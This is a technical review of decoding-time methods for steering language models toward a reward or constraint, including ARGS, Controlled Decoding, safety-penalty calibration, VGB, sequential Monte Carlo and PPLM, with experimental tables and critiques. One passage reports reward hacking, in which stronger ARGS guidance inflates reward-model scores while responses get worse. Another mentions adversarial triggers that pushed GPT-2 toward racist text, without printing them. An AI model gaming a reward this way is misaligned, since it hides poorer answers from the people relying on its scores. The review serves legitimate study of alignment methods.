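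All of these methods need the base model's token probabilities, though not necessarily for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which gave probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts also require the guide to divide text into the same tokens as the base model. A developer can reuse the guide, without retraining it, on a larger base model that divides text the same way, but the guide's estimates will still describe the old model's continuations. A reward model that reads plain text, as in ARGS, can in principle use a different vocabulary.

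Scoring only a short list of candidate tokens saves time, but it sets every other token's probability to zero. If the only token that leads to a good ending is not on the list, the decoder cannot select it, however good the guide is.

### When the learned value does not help

Wang and colleagues compared Controlled Decoding and ARGS on two open models, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from SHP, which draws on Reddit. The program always chose the candidate with the highest score instead of sampling. The figures are average rewards from the same reward model that guided the decoding, and they are comparable only within a row:

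| Base model and prompts | No guidance | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | No improvement | 1.87 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | No improvement | 2.97 |

On HH-RLHF, even weak guidance with the Skywork reward model made Llama's responses worse, and stronger guidance made them worse still. With another reward model, UltraRM, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, too small a gain to distinguish from noise. Doubling the training data did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or the value network's architecture.

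The evidence supports the conclusion that none of the value networks Wang and colleagues trained for this model predicted the final reward well enough, since a perfect U would not have made the responses worse at low strength. It does not support their broader claim that this is a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. They suggest that the network did not generalise because the training and test prompts led to very different responses. ARGS avoids training a value network by calling the reward model directly.

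ARGS did surprisingly well given its weak justification. One likely reason is that the test graded responses with the same reward model ARGS used to choose tokens. ARGS chooses each token so that the text so far scores well, and at the last token that text is the whole response. A high final reward therefore doesn't show that ARGS scored unfinished text correctly or sampled from π*.

Chittepu and colleagues found a different ranking. They tested an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. A reward model rated how helpful the responses were, and a separate cost model rated how harmful they were. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all produced less harmful but also less helpful responses than the base model. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other decoding-time method. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses instead, CD-Q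 was clearly the best of the three token-level methods.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to CD-Q's better-founded guide. That is plausible, but they used their own implementation of CD-Q and the same guidance weight of 2 for every token-level method. A weight that suits one reward scale can be far too strong for another, so oversteering may explain part of the loss in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues tuned the weight for each setting. Together, the two papers don't establish whether a learned value or a direct reward score is the better guide.

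### How strongly to steer

With the exact V, the exponent on V is always 1, and β alone controls the strength. Yang and Klein keep the exponent at 1 because scaling the classifier's output, which they note would be easy, would depart from Bayes' rule. Others choose a weight by trial. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2.0 for toxicity after comparing the reduction in toxic text with the loss of fluency, and used 3.2 for sentiment.

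A larger exponent can compensate for a weak guide, but it distorts the results of a good one. If the toy program squares the exact V for the hard target, it starts with A 90% of the time instead of 75%. Every text was already safe with the exact V, so squaring it only reduces variety.

Too much weight can also lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with the weight, 1/β, set between 0.5 and 2. The average reward rose with the weight, but at higher weights GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the responses as at least as good as the unguided ones. Capping each score at 2 prevented this.

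Capping the reward is crude, and Wang and colleagues propose a more selective change. They prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit B, the soft target earns the highest average original reward when every response above a threshold gets B and every response below it gets 0. The threshold differs for each prompt and equals the average original reward under the resulting distribution. In practice, they estimate it from about ten samples and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve. On Qwen3-8B, this raised Controlled Decoding's average reward from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. GPT-4 judged the new responses at least as good as those from the unmodified methods in about two thirds of comparisons, but this figure counts ties as wins, so the advantage is hard to judge.

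This approach changes the target but not the sampler. Wang and colleagues' motivating example is a model that gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, with β = 1. A reward difference of 1 in favour of the neutral answer raises its share to 23%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 69%. With only two possible answers, tripling the difference is the same as dividing β by three. The threshold has an effect that changing β can't reproduce only when there are more than two reward levels.

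### Calibrating a safety penalty

A system that should be both helpful and safe needs another weight. Chittepu and colleagues score each response with a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and combine the two:

rλ(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

Developers usually set the penalty λ by hand, but Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) derives it from a limit τ on the average cost. For a given λ, the soft target is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(rλ(x,y)/β), and its average cost never rises as λ increases. If the average cost already meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero. Otherwise, a binary search finds the λ at which the average cost equals τ.

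The search needs no new text for each λ. Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 responses from the base model for each of 2,000 prompts, and recalculated their weights as λ changed. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they used a deliberately high estimate of λ. The table gives their results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B. Lower costs are safer and can be negative:

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
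|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The penalty rises steeply near the end because the base model rarely writes responses with such low costs. This is the coverage problem again, since reweighting cannot produce responses missing from the samples.

Chittepu and colleagues state that the calibration is exact for methods such as best-of-n and only a heuristic for token-level guidance. The claim about best-of-n is too strong, because the calculation assumes samples from the soft target at a particular β, while best-of-n has no β and generally does not sample from that target. The measured harm scores are close to the limits, which is good evidence that the procedure works here, but not a guarantee. The limit applies to the average harm score, so many harmless responses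 can offset a few very harmful ones. LARA sets only the balance between helpfulness and harm, and the overall guidance weight for the token-level methods was still fixed at 2.

The toy case shows how the calibration can go wrong in token-level guidance. Suppose all texts are equally helpful, unsafe texts have a cost of 1 and safe ones 0, and the limit is 10% unsafe text. With β = 0.5, the calibrated λ is 0.90, and a sampler with the exact V would produce exactly 10% unsafe text. A guide that uses the expected cost would produce 8.5%, which is safer than the limit requires. A cost model that scores only the text so far might rate A and B equally harmless. The program would then pick between them at random and produce 15% unsafe text, which is over the limit.

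## What happens when the word-by-word scores are slightly wrong?

The guides in the previous section only estimate V, the look-ahead value. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a guide's estimates can be nearly correct for every partial text and still lead to a distribution far from π*. The program uses the guide at every token, so small errors accumulate over a long response.

### A 10% error, repeated at every word

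Suppose a model writes a fixed number of words and picks each one from *red*, *blue* and *green* with equal probability. The hard target forbids *green*, so under π* each word is equally likely to be *red* or *blue*. The guide is exact except that it overrates any partial text ending in *red* by 10%. The program then picks *red* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, at each position. Every response is still acceptable because the program never writes *green*, but *red* appears more often than it would under π*.

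Total variation distance equals half the sum of |π(y|x) − π*(y|x)| over all responses, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same response. It is also the gap in probability on the event where the two differ most, which here is a high count of *red*. In 1,000 words, the guided program writes more than 512 reds about 77.4% of the time, while the target does so 22.6% of the time, which gives a distance of 0.55. A normal approximation gives these figures for other lengths:

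| Words | Average reds, target | Average reds, guided | Typical variation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | ±5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | ±16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | ±50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of red grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random variation grows only with the square root of the length. In real text, a phrase or topic that the guide scores slightly too high might appear too often.

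Under the exact rule, the intermediate values of V cancel over a whole response. With an inexact guide G, the cancellation is incomplete. Let N be the average of G one token later:

N(x, y<t) = Σ π0(yt|x, y<t) · G(x, y≤t)

where the sum runs over all candidates for yt. The guided program then produces y with a probability proportional to

π0(y|x) · G(x,y) · m1 · m2 · … · mT, where mt = G(x, y<t) / N(x, y<t)

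If G scores finished responses correctly, the first two factors give the target, and the entire error comes from the mismatches m1 to mT. In the example, the mismatch is 1.048 after a red and 0.952 after a blue.

Zhu and Lu call this kind of one-step inconsistency the Bellman error. Their guarantee requires it to shrink in proportion to 1/T because mismatches can compound across steps. Over 1,000 steps, mismatches of 1% can compound to a factor of 21,000, while mismatches of 0.1% can compound to a factor of at most 2.72.

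### A score that arrives one word late

In a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the model writes zeros and ones with equal probability. The reward is the share of ones and β is 1/T, so the soft target picks a one with probability 0.731. The guide scores each partial text with the exact value of the text one token shorter. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the program picks between them at random, as the base model does. The penalised objective J stays at 0.50, although the best possible value is 0.62.

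Something similar could easily happen in practice, since a complete sentence or line of code is usually easier to judge than half of one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a test around this. The model writes bits in groups of four or five, and the last bit of each group records whether the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A response is correct if every group ends in 0. The second-to-last bit determines whether a group will end in 0, but neural networks have great difficulty learning odd-or-even rules. One token later, the result is visible in the text. If the guide offers no help at the second-to-last bits, a token-by-token program gets ten groups right about once in 1,000 attempts.

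### A guide that is exact for another target

Errors do not build up, however, if G is the exact value function of some other target. G then always equals its own average one token later, so every mismatch is 1 and the program samples exactly from that other target. The only error is the distance between that target and the intended one. If the other target's weights for finished responses are within 10% of the correct ones, this total variation distance is at most 0.048 at any length, compared with 0.55 in the red and blue example at 1,000 words.

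One such guide is the ratio q(y≤t|x)/π0(y≤t|x), where q is any other language model. Using it with the base model reproduces q. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this exception explains why guides defined implicitly, through a model's probabilities, have seemed more effective than guides trained directly to predict a value. They add that implicit guides may be harder to learn, which makes sense if it means learning a whole language model. DExperts also uses a ratio of two models, but neither is the base model, so the exception doesn't generally cover it.

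### Deleting words as well as adding them

The late guide gives no help in choosing the next token, but it does show whether the previous one was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses this information by sometimes deleting the last token. From a partial text y≤t, it assigns these weights to its possible moves:

- deleting the last token: G(x, y≤t)
- adding a candidate yt+1: π0(yt+1|x, y≤t) · G(x, y≤t+1)

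At each step, the algorithm stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise picks a move in proportion to the weights. Without these pauses, the text would alternate between odd and even lengths and never settle into a stable distribution. In the example with the late guide, if the text is incomplete, a move deletes a final zero 65% of the time and a final one 41% of the time.

The partial texts form a tree in which a branch connects each text to every text one token longer. The branch that leads to y≤t has weight π0(y≤t|x) · G(x, y≤t). At each text, VGB picks among the connected branches, forward or back, in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a random walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A finished response is a leaf, so it has only one branch. If the program uses the true weight W for finished responses, that branch has weight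 π0(y|x) · W(x,y), which is the target π* up to a constant. Errors in G for unfinished texts therefore change how long the walk takes and how much time it spends on unfinished texts, but the finished responses still follow π*.

The toy case with the hard target shows this with an uninformative guide that gives both first words the value 0.6. After A, VGB can delete the word (weight 0.6) or add the safe ending (weight 0.9), so it deletes 40% of the time. After B, deletion has the same weight but the safe ending has only 0.3, so VGB deletes 67% of the time. In the long run, finished texts start with A three times as often as with B, which is exactly the correct ratio.

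### What VGB assumes, and what it costs

The main theorem requires the true weights of finished responses and a guide that is within a fixed factor 1 + ε of V for every partial text. The walk then comes close to its long-run distribution after roughly T² · (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. It may stop on an unfinished text, so the program has to repeat it about T times, which brings the total to roughly T³ steps. A known modification that makes the walk spend more time on finished responses reduces this to roughly T² steps, and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind can't do better.

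For 1,000 tokens, T² is a million steps, compared with a thousand for ordinary guided decoding. Rejecting whole responses would be far slower, taking about 10^176 draws to get 1,000 words without *green*.

The condition on the guide is hard to meet because it applies to every partial text, including those that never appear in training. A second theorem requires only a small average error on partial texts from π* and does not need the true weights. However, it guarantees only that VGB gives most of the target's responses at least a certain fraction of their proper probability. For 32 tokens and a guide with ε = 0.1, that fraction is about 1/18,600 for all but 10% of the target's responses. The paper shows that running best-of-n on several responses from VGB can still compete with π* on reward.

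Training on the base model's own responses does not guarantee either condition. It keeps the average error small on text the base model writes, but the target may favour beginnings that the base model almost never produces. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the average error on the base model's text is exponentially small, yet the guide contains too little information for any algorithm to recover the target.

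### How VGB did in tests

The experiments use a faster version that stops at the first finished response, which Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the output. In the toy case with the uninformative guide, this version's output starts with A 64% of the time, which is closer to the correct 75% than the 50% from a program that never deletes.

Their main test with a language model used strings of balanced brackets. They trained a small transformer on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and then asked it to complete a beginning made up of round brackets, which it rarely did correctly. A guide trained on 10,000 of its attempts steered each method. A step is one token added or deleted, and for best-of-8 the count includes discarded candidates:

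| Method | Correct | Different correct answers in 3,000 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided, token by token | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-8 at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best candidate at every token gave slightly more correct answers than VGB, but it kept returning the same few answers. VGB made far fewer mistakes than ordinary guided decoding without losing variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by about 80%.

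In a further comparison on twelve beginnings, the program checked finished strings with the true rule, so all outputs were correct and only their distribution could be wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how far the positions of opening brackets departed from those in exact samples. The average error was 0.39 for token-by-token guidance and 0.25 for VGB, which had the lower error on all twelve beginnings. With momentum, VGB was about as inaccurate as token-by-token guidance. Rejecting whole responses would have had no error, and it took between 276 and 981 steps, compared with 315 to 508 for VGB. For completions this short, VGB saves little compared with an exact method. Its advantage should appear in longer texts, where the number of steps needed for rejection grows exponentially.

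On the odd-or-even test, VGB found correct answers faster than token-by-token guidance once the guide had some training, and the gap grew with the number of groups. Results were similar for the red and blue example with a trained guide. VGB was closer to the target in KL divergence, and its advantage grew as the length rose from five to ten words.

The results for Python code were less clear. The task was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to write a test case for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The types of object and the share of distinct answers did not clearly differ. VGB's advantage in accuracy on this task disappeared when the guide used only the model's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over the whole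 response.

VGB also works without a trained guide. In the earlier experiment on writing without the letter "e", where the base model produced only 6 acceptable texts in 10,000, VGB was the method that could delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues set G to α^(T−t) for a text of t tokens without an "e", and to zero for any other. α has no effect on a simple ban on the letter, but in VGB it controls deletion. If the base model gives a share p of its probability to permitted tokens, a move deletes with probability α/(α + p). With α = 0.1, this is 10% when p is 0.9, and 67% when p is 0.05, so VGB tends to back out of phrases that leave few permitted words. Its texts were more coherent than the ban's across a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model also assigned them higher probability. These texts had at most 32 tokens, so the experiments don't show whether VGB takes too much compute for responses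 of several hundred.

### Keeping several partial texts

Another remedy writes several responses side by side and shifts effort towards the promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is an established statistical method for this, and Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models. The program keeps K partial texts, which statisticians call particles, and repeats three operations:

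1. It adds a token to each text, drawn from a proposal distribution q. This can be the base model or the guided rule.
2. It gives each text the weight π0(yt|x, y<t)/q(yt|x, y<t) · G(x, y≤t)/G(x, y<t). At the last token, the true weight W(x,y) replaces G(x, y≤t).
3. It draws K texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Texts with high weights get copied, while others disappear.

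After the last token, SMC returns one response, chosen in proportion to the weights. If q is the guided rule, then at each token before the last, the weight in step 2 is N(x, y<t)/G(x, y<t), which equals 1/mt. SMC thus compensates for the mismatch that guided decoding introduces at each token. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) stress in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the final target remains π* however the guide scores unfinished text. The guide (their "twist function") determines how many texts SMC needs to get close to π*.

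Lew and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as beam search. But beam search always keeps the highest-scoring texts, and Rohatgi and colleagues show how this can fail even with the exact V. For example, a model might write twenty random bits. A response starting with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. A response starting with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. The average reward is 1/512 after a 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0, so a beam search that keeps up to 512 texts discards every text starting with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling from the target, which weights each response by its reward, produces a response starting with 0 a third of the time, and that response always has a reward of 1.

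### Too few partial texts

With K = 1, there is nothing to compare a text with, so its weight has no effect and all the errors of the proposal remain. Zhu and Lu prove that a single guided text cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the guide is perfect. More texts remove the bias gradually. In the toy case, let a ban on unsafe endings serve as the proposal. The correcting weight is the probability of a permitted ending, 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B:

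| Partial texts | Share starting with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 69.4% |
| 10 | 73.0% |
| Target | 75.0% |

Longer texts need more guided responses. If the program skips step 3 and applies all the weights at the end, the method is importance sampling, and the weights become very uneven. In the red and blue example, it takes about ten guided responses to match one exact draw at 1,000 words, and about seven billion at 10,000. Resampling along the way prevents this by dropping weak texts before their errors multiply.

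Resampling has its own drawbacks when K is small. Each round loses some texts by chance, and the remaining texts become more closely related. With ten texts and equal weights, all of them descend from a single text after about 18 rounds on average. If the program resampled at every token of a 500-token response, the candidates would usually differ only near the end. Resampling may also eliminate a good opening early because the guide gave it a low score, and SMC, unlike VGB, cannot return to it. The usual precaution is to resample only when the weights have become uneven.

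Zhao and colleagues tested this trade-off on a rare event, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier labels toxic with more than 99% confidence. Developers look for such outputs when they test a model for bad behaviour, but drawing one from the base model can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. SMC with the same proposal and a learned guide sampled almost exactly from the target, but only with many partial texts. Using the guided rule as the proposal reduced the number needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no visible difference. This suggests that when a guide is good enough, most of the benefit comes from using it to choose tokens.

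They could judge accuracy because SMC also estimates Z. The average weight at each step, multiplied over all steps, is an unbiased estimate, and its logarithm is on average too low. If one exact sample from the target is available, a variant gives an estimate that is on average too high. The gap between the two limits how far the sampler can be from π*. Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to measure how far guided decoding with a single text lies from its target, in nats:

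| How they trained the guide | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Telling target texts from base texts | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| Classifier, as in FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

The paper's own contrastive method raises the guide's score for beginnings of target responses and lowers it for beginnings that the guide currently makes likely. In the last task, the model had to write 15 tokens that lead naturally into ten given ones. A distance of 20 nats is very large for 15 tokens, so learned guides can fail badly on short text too if the condition is specific enough.

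### Does a closer match give better answers?

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies SMC to Python code for data science, database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. The system needs no trained guide. It uses fast checks, such as a grammar, to ban tokens, and corrects for the distortion this causes by multiplying each text's weight by the share of probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Slower checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case, would take too long to run on every candidate token, so the system applies them only to the K texts it already has.

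With this system, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. SMC also did better than methods that apply the checks only at the end, while using a fifth to a tenth as many texts. Loula and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the weight correction, the computationally intensive checks and the resampling all contributed. The methods that gave the best answers were also closer to the target in KL divergence. These results are good evidence that sampling the posterior accurately can help in tasks with checkable answers, although some of the gain comes from having more information about each text.

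Zhu and Lu compare bounds on the computation each remedy needs when the guide's Bellman error is at most proportional to 1/T. Let δ be the permitted total variation distance, and L the largest factor by which the guide's value can change in one step. The bound for SMC grows as L⁶ · T²/δ, and the one for VGB as L · T³ · log(1/δ), ignoring other logarithmic factors. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the SMC bound by ten and the VGB bound by about 1.5. A third method, whose bound grows at the same rate as VGB's, generates one guided text at a time and uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard statistical test, to decide whether each new response replaces the current one. All three bounds are upper limits, so they don't settle which method is faster in practice. SMC can extend its K texts in parallel, while VGB has to make its moves one after another.

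## How does PPLM steer a model through its hidden activations?

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) changes the hidden activations from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities, whereas the methods so far choose among the model's responses or rescale those probabilities. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) pairs a language model, whose weights stay fixed, with a small attribute classifier. Before each token, PPLM shifts the model's activations along the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's score fastest.

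### One token, step by step

Modern language models are transformers, which are networks with many layers. For each token the model has read, every layer stores two vectors, called a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the stored keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. The keys and values are kept in a cache, H, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The earlier text affects later predictions only through H, so changing H changes how the model continues. Dathathri and colleagues describe these changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

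For each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the model as usual and keeps the original distribution π0(yt|x, y<t).
2. It sets a shift ΔH to zero and computes the probability p(a|H + ΔH) that the classifier gives to the desired attribute a.
3. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, and moves ΔH a small step in that direction. It repeats this update 3 to 10 times.
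4. It runs the model again with the cache H + ΔH, which gives a modified next-token distribution p̃.
5. It mixes p̃ with the original distribution and samples a token from the result.

The update in step 3 is

ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^c

where g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and η is the step size. The program computes the length separately for each layer. With c = 1, the setting for sentiment, every step has length η however steep the gradient is.

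Following the classifier alone would soon produce unnatural text that happens to score well, so PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a penalty for moving the next-token distribution away from the original. The gradient g is then the gradient of

log p(a|H + ΔH) − 0.01 · KL(p̃‖π0)

The second safeguard is the mix in step 5, a weighted geometric mean:

q(yt) ∝ p̃(yt)^w · π0(yt|x, y<t)^(1−w)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. Suppose there are only two candidate words. The modified model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the original model gives each 0.5. With w = 0.9, the first word's odds are 4^0.9, or 3.48 to one, so the mixed probabilities are 0.777 and 0.223.

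This penalizes unlikely words only slightly. If the base model gives a word a probability of 0.001, the factor π0^0.1 is 0.5. If the modified model gives the same word a probability of 0.5, its probability after mixing would still be 0.33, over 300 times what the base model gave it.

The updates make PPLM slow. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ten updates for one token take at least as much computation as generating 30 ordinary tokens.

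### A word list or a one-layer classifier

The simplest classifier is a list of words about a topic, which Dathathri and colleagues call a bag of words. It needs no training. Its score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|H + ΔH) = log Σ p̃(w), summed over the words w in the list

The space list, for example, has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". Raising the probability of these words through the cache also makes related words that aren't on the list more likely. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Weighted decoding with the same list cannot directly make related words more likely, because it gives a bonus only to the listed words.

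The text should mention the topic, but not every word should be about it. PPLM therefore divides each gradient by the largest gradient norm so far instead of the current norm, which makes the updates smaller when a word from the topic list would be out of place. It also changes only the keys and values of the last five tokens, which produced more fluent text.

For attributes that a list of words can't capture, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters. The classifier predicts the attribute from the average of the language model's output vectors over the text so far. Dathathri and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews.

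This classifier has to score a text that includes the next token, but PPLM hasn't chosen that token yet, and one can't take a gradient through a random choice. PPLM therefore feeds the model the average of all possible tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them), weighted by p̃. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. Suppose, as a simplification, that each embedding is a single number and the classifier applies the logistic function to it. If two equally likely tokens have embeddings 4 and −1, their scores are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63, but their average embedding is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82.

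### What the experiments found

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They compared the base model with three alternatives. Reranking draws ten texts from the base model, discards repetitive ones and keeps those that the classifier scores highest. Steering shifts the activations and draws one text. The last alternative combines the two. Annotators saw texts in pairs and judged which had the desired attribute, and three people judged each pair. The table gives the percentage of texts with the attribute:

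| Attribute | Base model | Reranking | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven topics, average | 11.1 | 15.8 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Sentiment, average | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |
| – positive | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
| – negative | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Clickbait | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

(The paper's prose swaps the topic figures for the base model and reranking. The figures here come from its tables.)

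Reranking can only return a text that the base model has already drawn, so it works best when the attribute is fairly common. If 34.8% of texts are negative, ten draws will include at least one negative text 99% of the time. If 3.7% are positive, ten draws will include a positive text just 31% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues say this is why reranking helped much more with sentiment than with topics.

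That can't be the whole explanation, because positive texts were the rarest of all and reranking still raised their share to 28.1%, close to the limit of 31%. The sentiment experiment also selected more strictly. It kept only the best of ten texts, while the topic experiment kept the best three, so even a perfect judge would have reached only about a third on topics. Negative sentiment reached 54.8% against a limit of 99% because the classifier made errors, not because there were too few candidates.

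Steering changes what the model is likely to write, so it can help even when the base model almost never produces text with the desired attribute. It raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but it hardly changed the share of negative texts and made clickbait slightly less common. Combining steering with reranking did best on the topic average, on both sentiments and on clickbait, because steering produced more suitable candidates for reranking to choose from. Steering alone did slightly better on two of the seven topics, religion and politics.

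On a scale from 1 to 5, steering also reduced the text's fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 for sentiment and from 3.60 to 3.39 for topics. Reranking the steered texts raised these scores to 3.29 and 3.52. Perplexity, an automatic measure, did not reflect the drop for sentiment, since it was 42.1 for the base model and 41.8 with steering.

In one comparison, weighted decoding matched the topic in 35.7% of texts and PPLM with reranking did so in 47.8%. Weighted decoding multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 before rescaling. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that shifting activations works better than shifting the output distribution. The evidence for this is mixed, because weighted decoding had no reranking and sampled from the five most probable words, while PPLM sampled from ten. Results also varied by topic. For legal text, weighted decoding reached 63.3%, compared with 40.6% for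 PPLM with reranking in the main experiment.

A larger step size strengthens the control, but too large a step makes the text repetitive. With the opening "The potato" and the topic science, a step size of 0.01 led to sentences about researchers and genetically modified crops. At 0.05, the text soon became the word "experiment" repeated over and over. Such repetition could occur even at 0.03, but stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced it.

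### Large gains on adversarial prompts, unclear ones elsewhere

To make text less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on comments labelled for toxicity and moved the activations in the direction that lowers the classifier's toxicity score, without reranking. Four volunteers labelled the resulting texts as toxic or not.

The first test used ten adversarial triggers, nearly meaningless strings that an algorithm had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. PPLM reduced the number of toxic continuations from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%), and the rate fell sharply for every trigger.

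They also used three ordinary prompts, each the name of a group of people. The appendix gives the counts:

| Prompt | Toxic, base model | Toxic, PPLM | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and the rate for the last prompt rose from 8% to 10%. The p-values are meant to test for a fall in toxicity, but the last one fits a test for a rise, and a test for a fall would give about 0.64. Even with the prompts combined, the fall from 15 to 10 toxic texts out of 150 could easily be chance. The paper's main text states that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but these counts don't show whether it works or fails. Reliably detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take more than 400 texts per prompt for each method.

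The triggers may also have been unusually easy to counter. The algorithm optimised them against the unmodified GPT-2, so almost any change to the activations might have weakened their effect. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would have tested this. An attacker who knew about PPLM could also optimise new triggers against the steered model.

### Does PPLM sample from the posterior?

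Dathathri and colleagues write that PPLM samples from

p(y|x, a) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(a|x, y)

This is the soft target with the classifier's log-probability as the reward and β = 1. Later papers have repeated the claim that PPLM samples from this distribution, including *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022), which adapts the idea to a model that rewrites existing text.

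The claim rests on an analogy with Langevin sampling, a way to draw from a distribution over continuous quantities by using gradients. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, give the standard update. For a target density proportional to exp(U(h)), it is

h ← h + (ε/2) · ∇U(h) + √ε · ξ

where ε is the step size and ξ is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient pulls h towards probable values, and the noise keeps it from settling on the most probable one.

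If the target is a standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1, repeated updates produce a variance of 1.03 with ε = 0.1 and 1.33 with ε = 1. Without the noise, h moves to the peak and stays there, so the variance is zero. The Metropolis-adjusted version of the algorithm removes the error caused by the finite step size by treating each update as a proposal and accepting or rejecting it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

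Dathathri and colleagues cite an approximate form of that adjusted version as their inspiration, but PPLM has neither the noise nor the accept–reject step. Given the same preceding text, it always computes the same ΔH, and only the final choice of token is random. Its updates are a few steps of gradient ascent, an optimisation method, and are not guaranteed to lead to the posterior.

Adding the missing parts would not be enough, because the score that PPLM increases is also wrong for this purpose. The exact rule for the next token requires the look-ahead value V, but PPLM's classifier looks only one token ahead and scores the text as it stands. It was trained on complete film-review sentences, which gives it little information about how often the base model's unfinished texts will end well.

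In the toy case, V for the hard target is 0.9 after the first word A and 0.3 after B. Suppose that PPLM's classifier somehow knew these two values, that its score for a blend of A and B were their exact weighted average, and that the program continued its updates until the penalised score stopped rising:

| KL weight | Share starting with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.01 (PPLM) | practically 100% |
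| Target | 75% |

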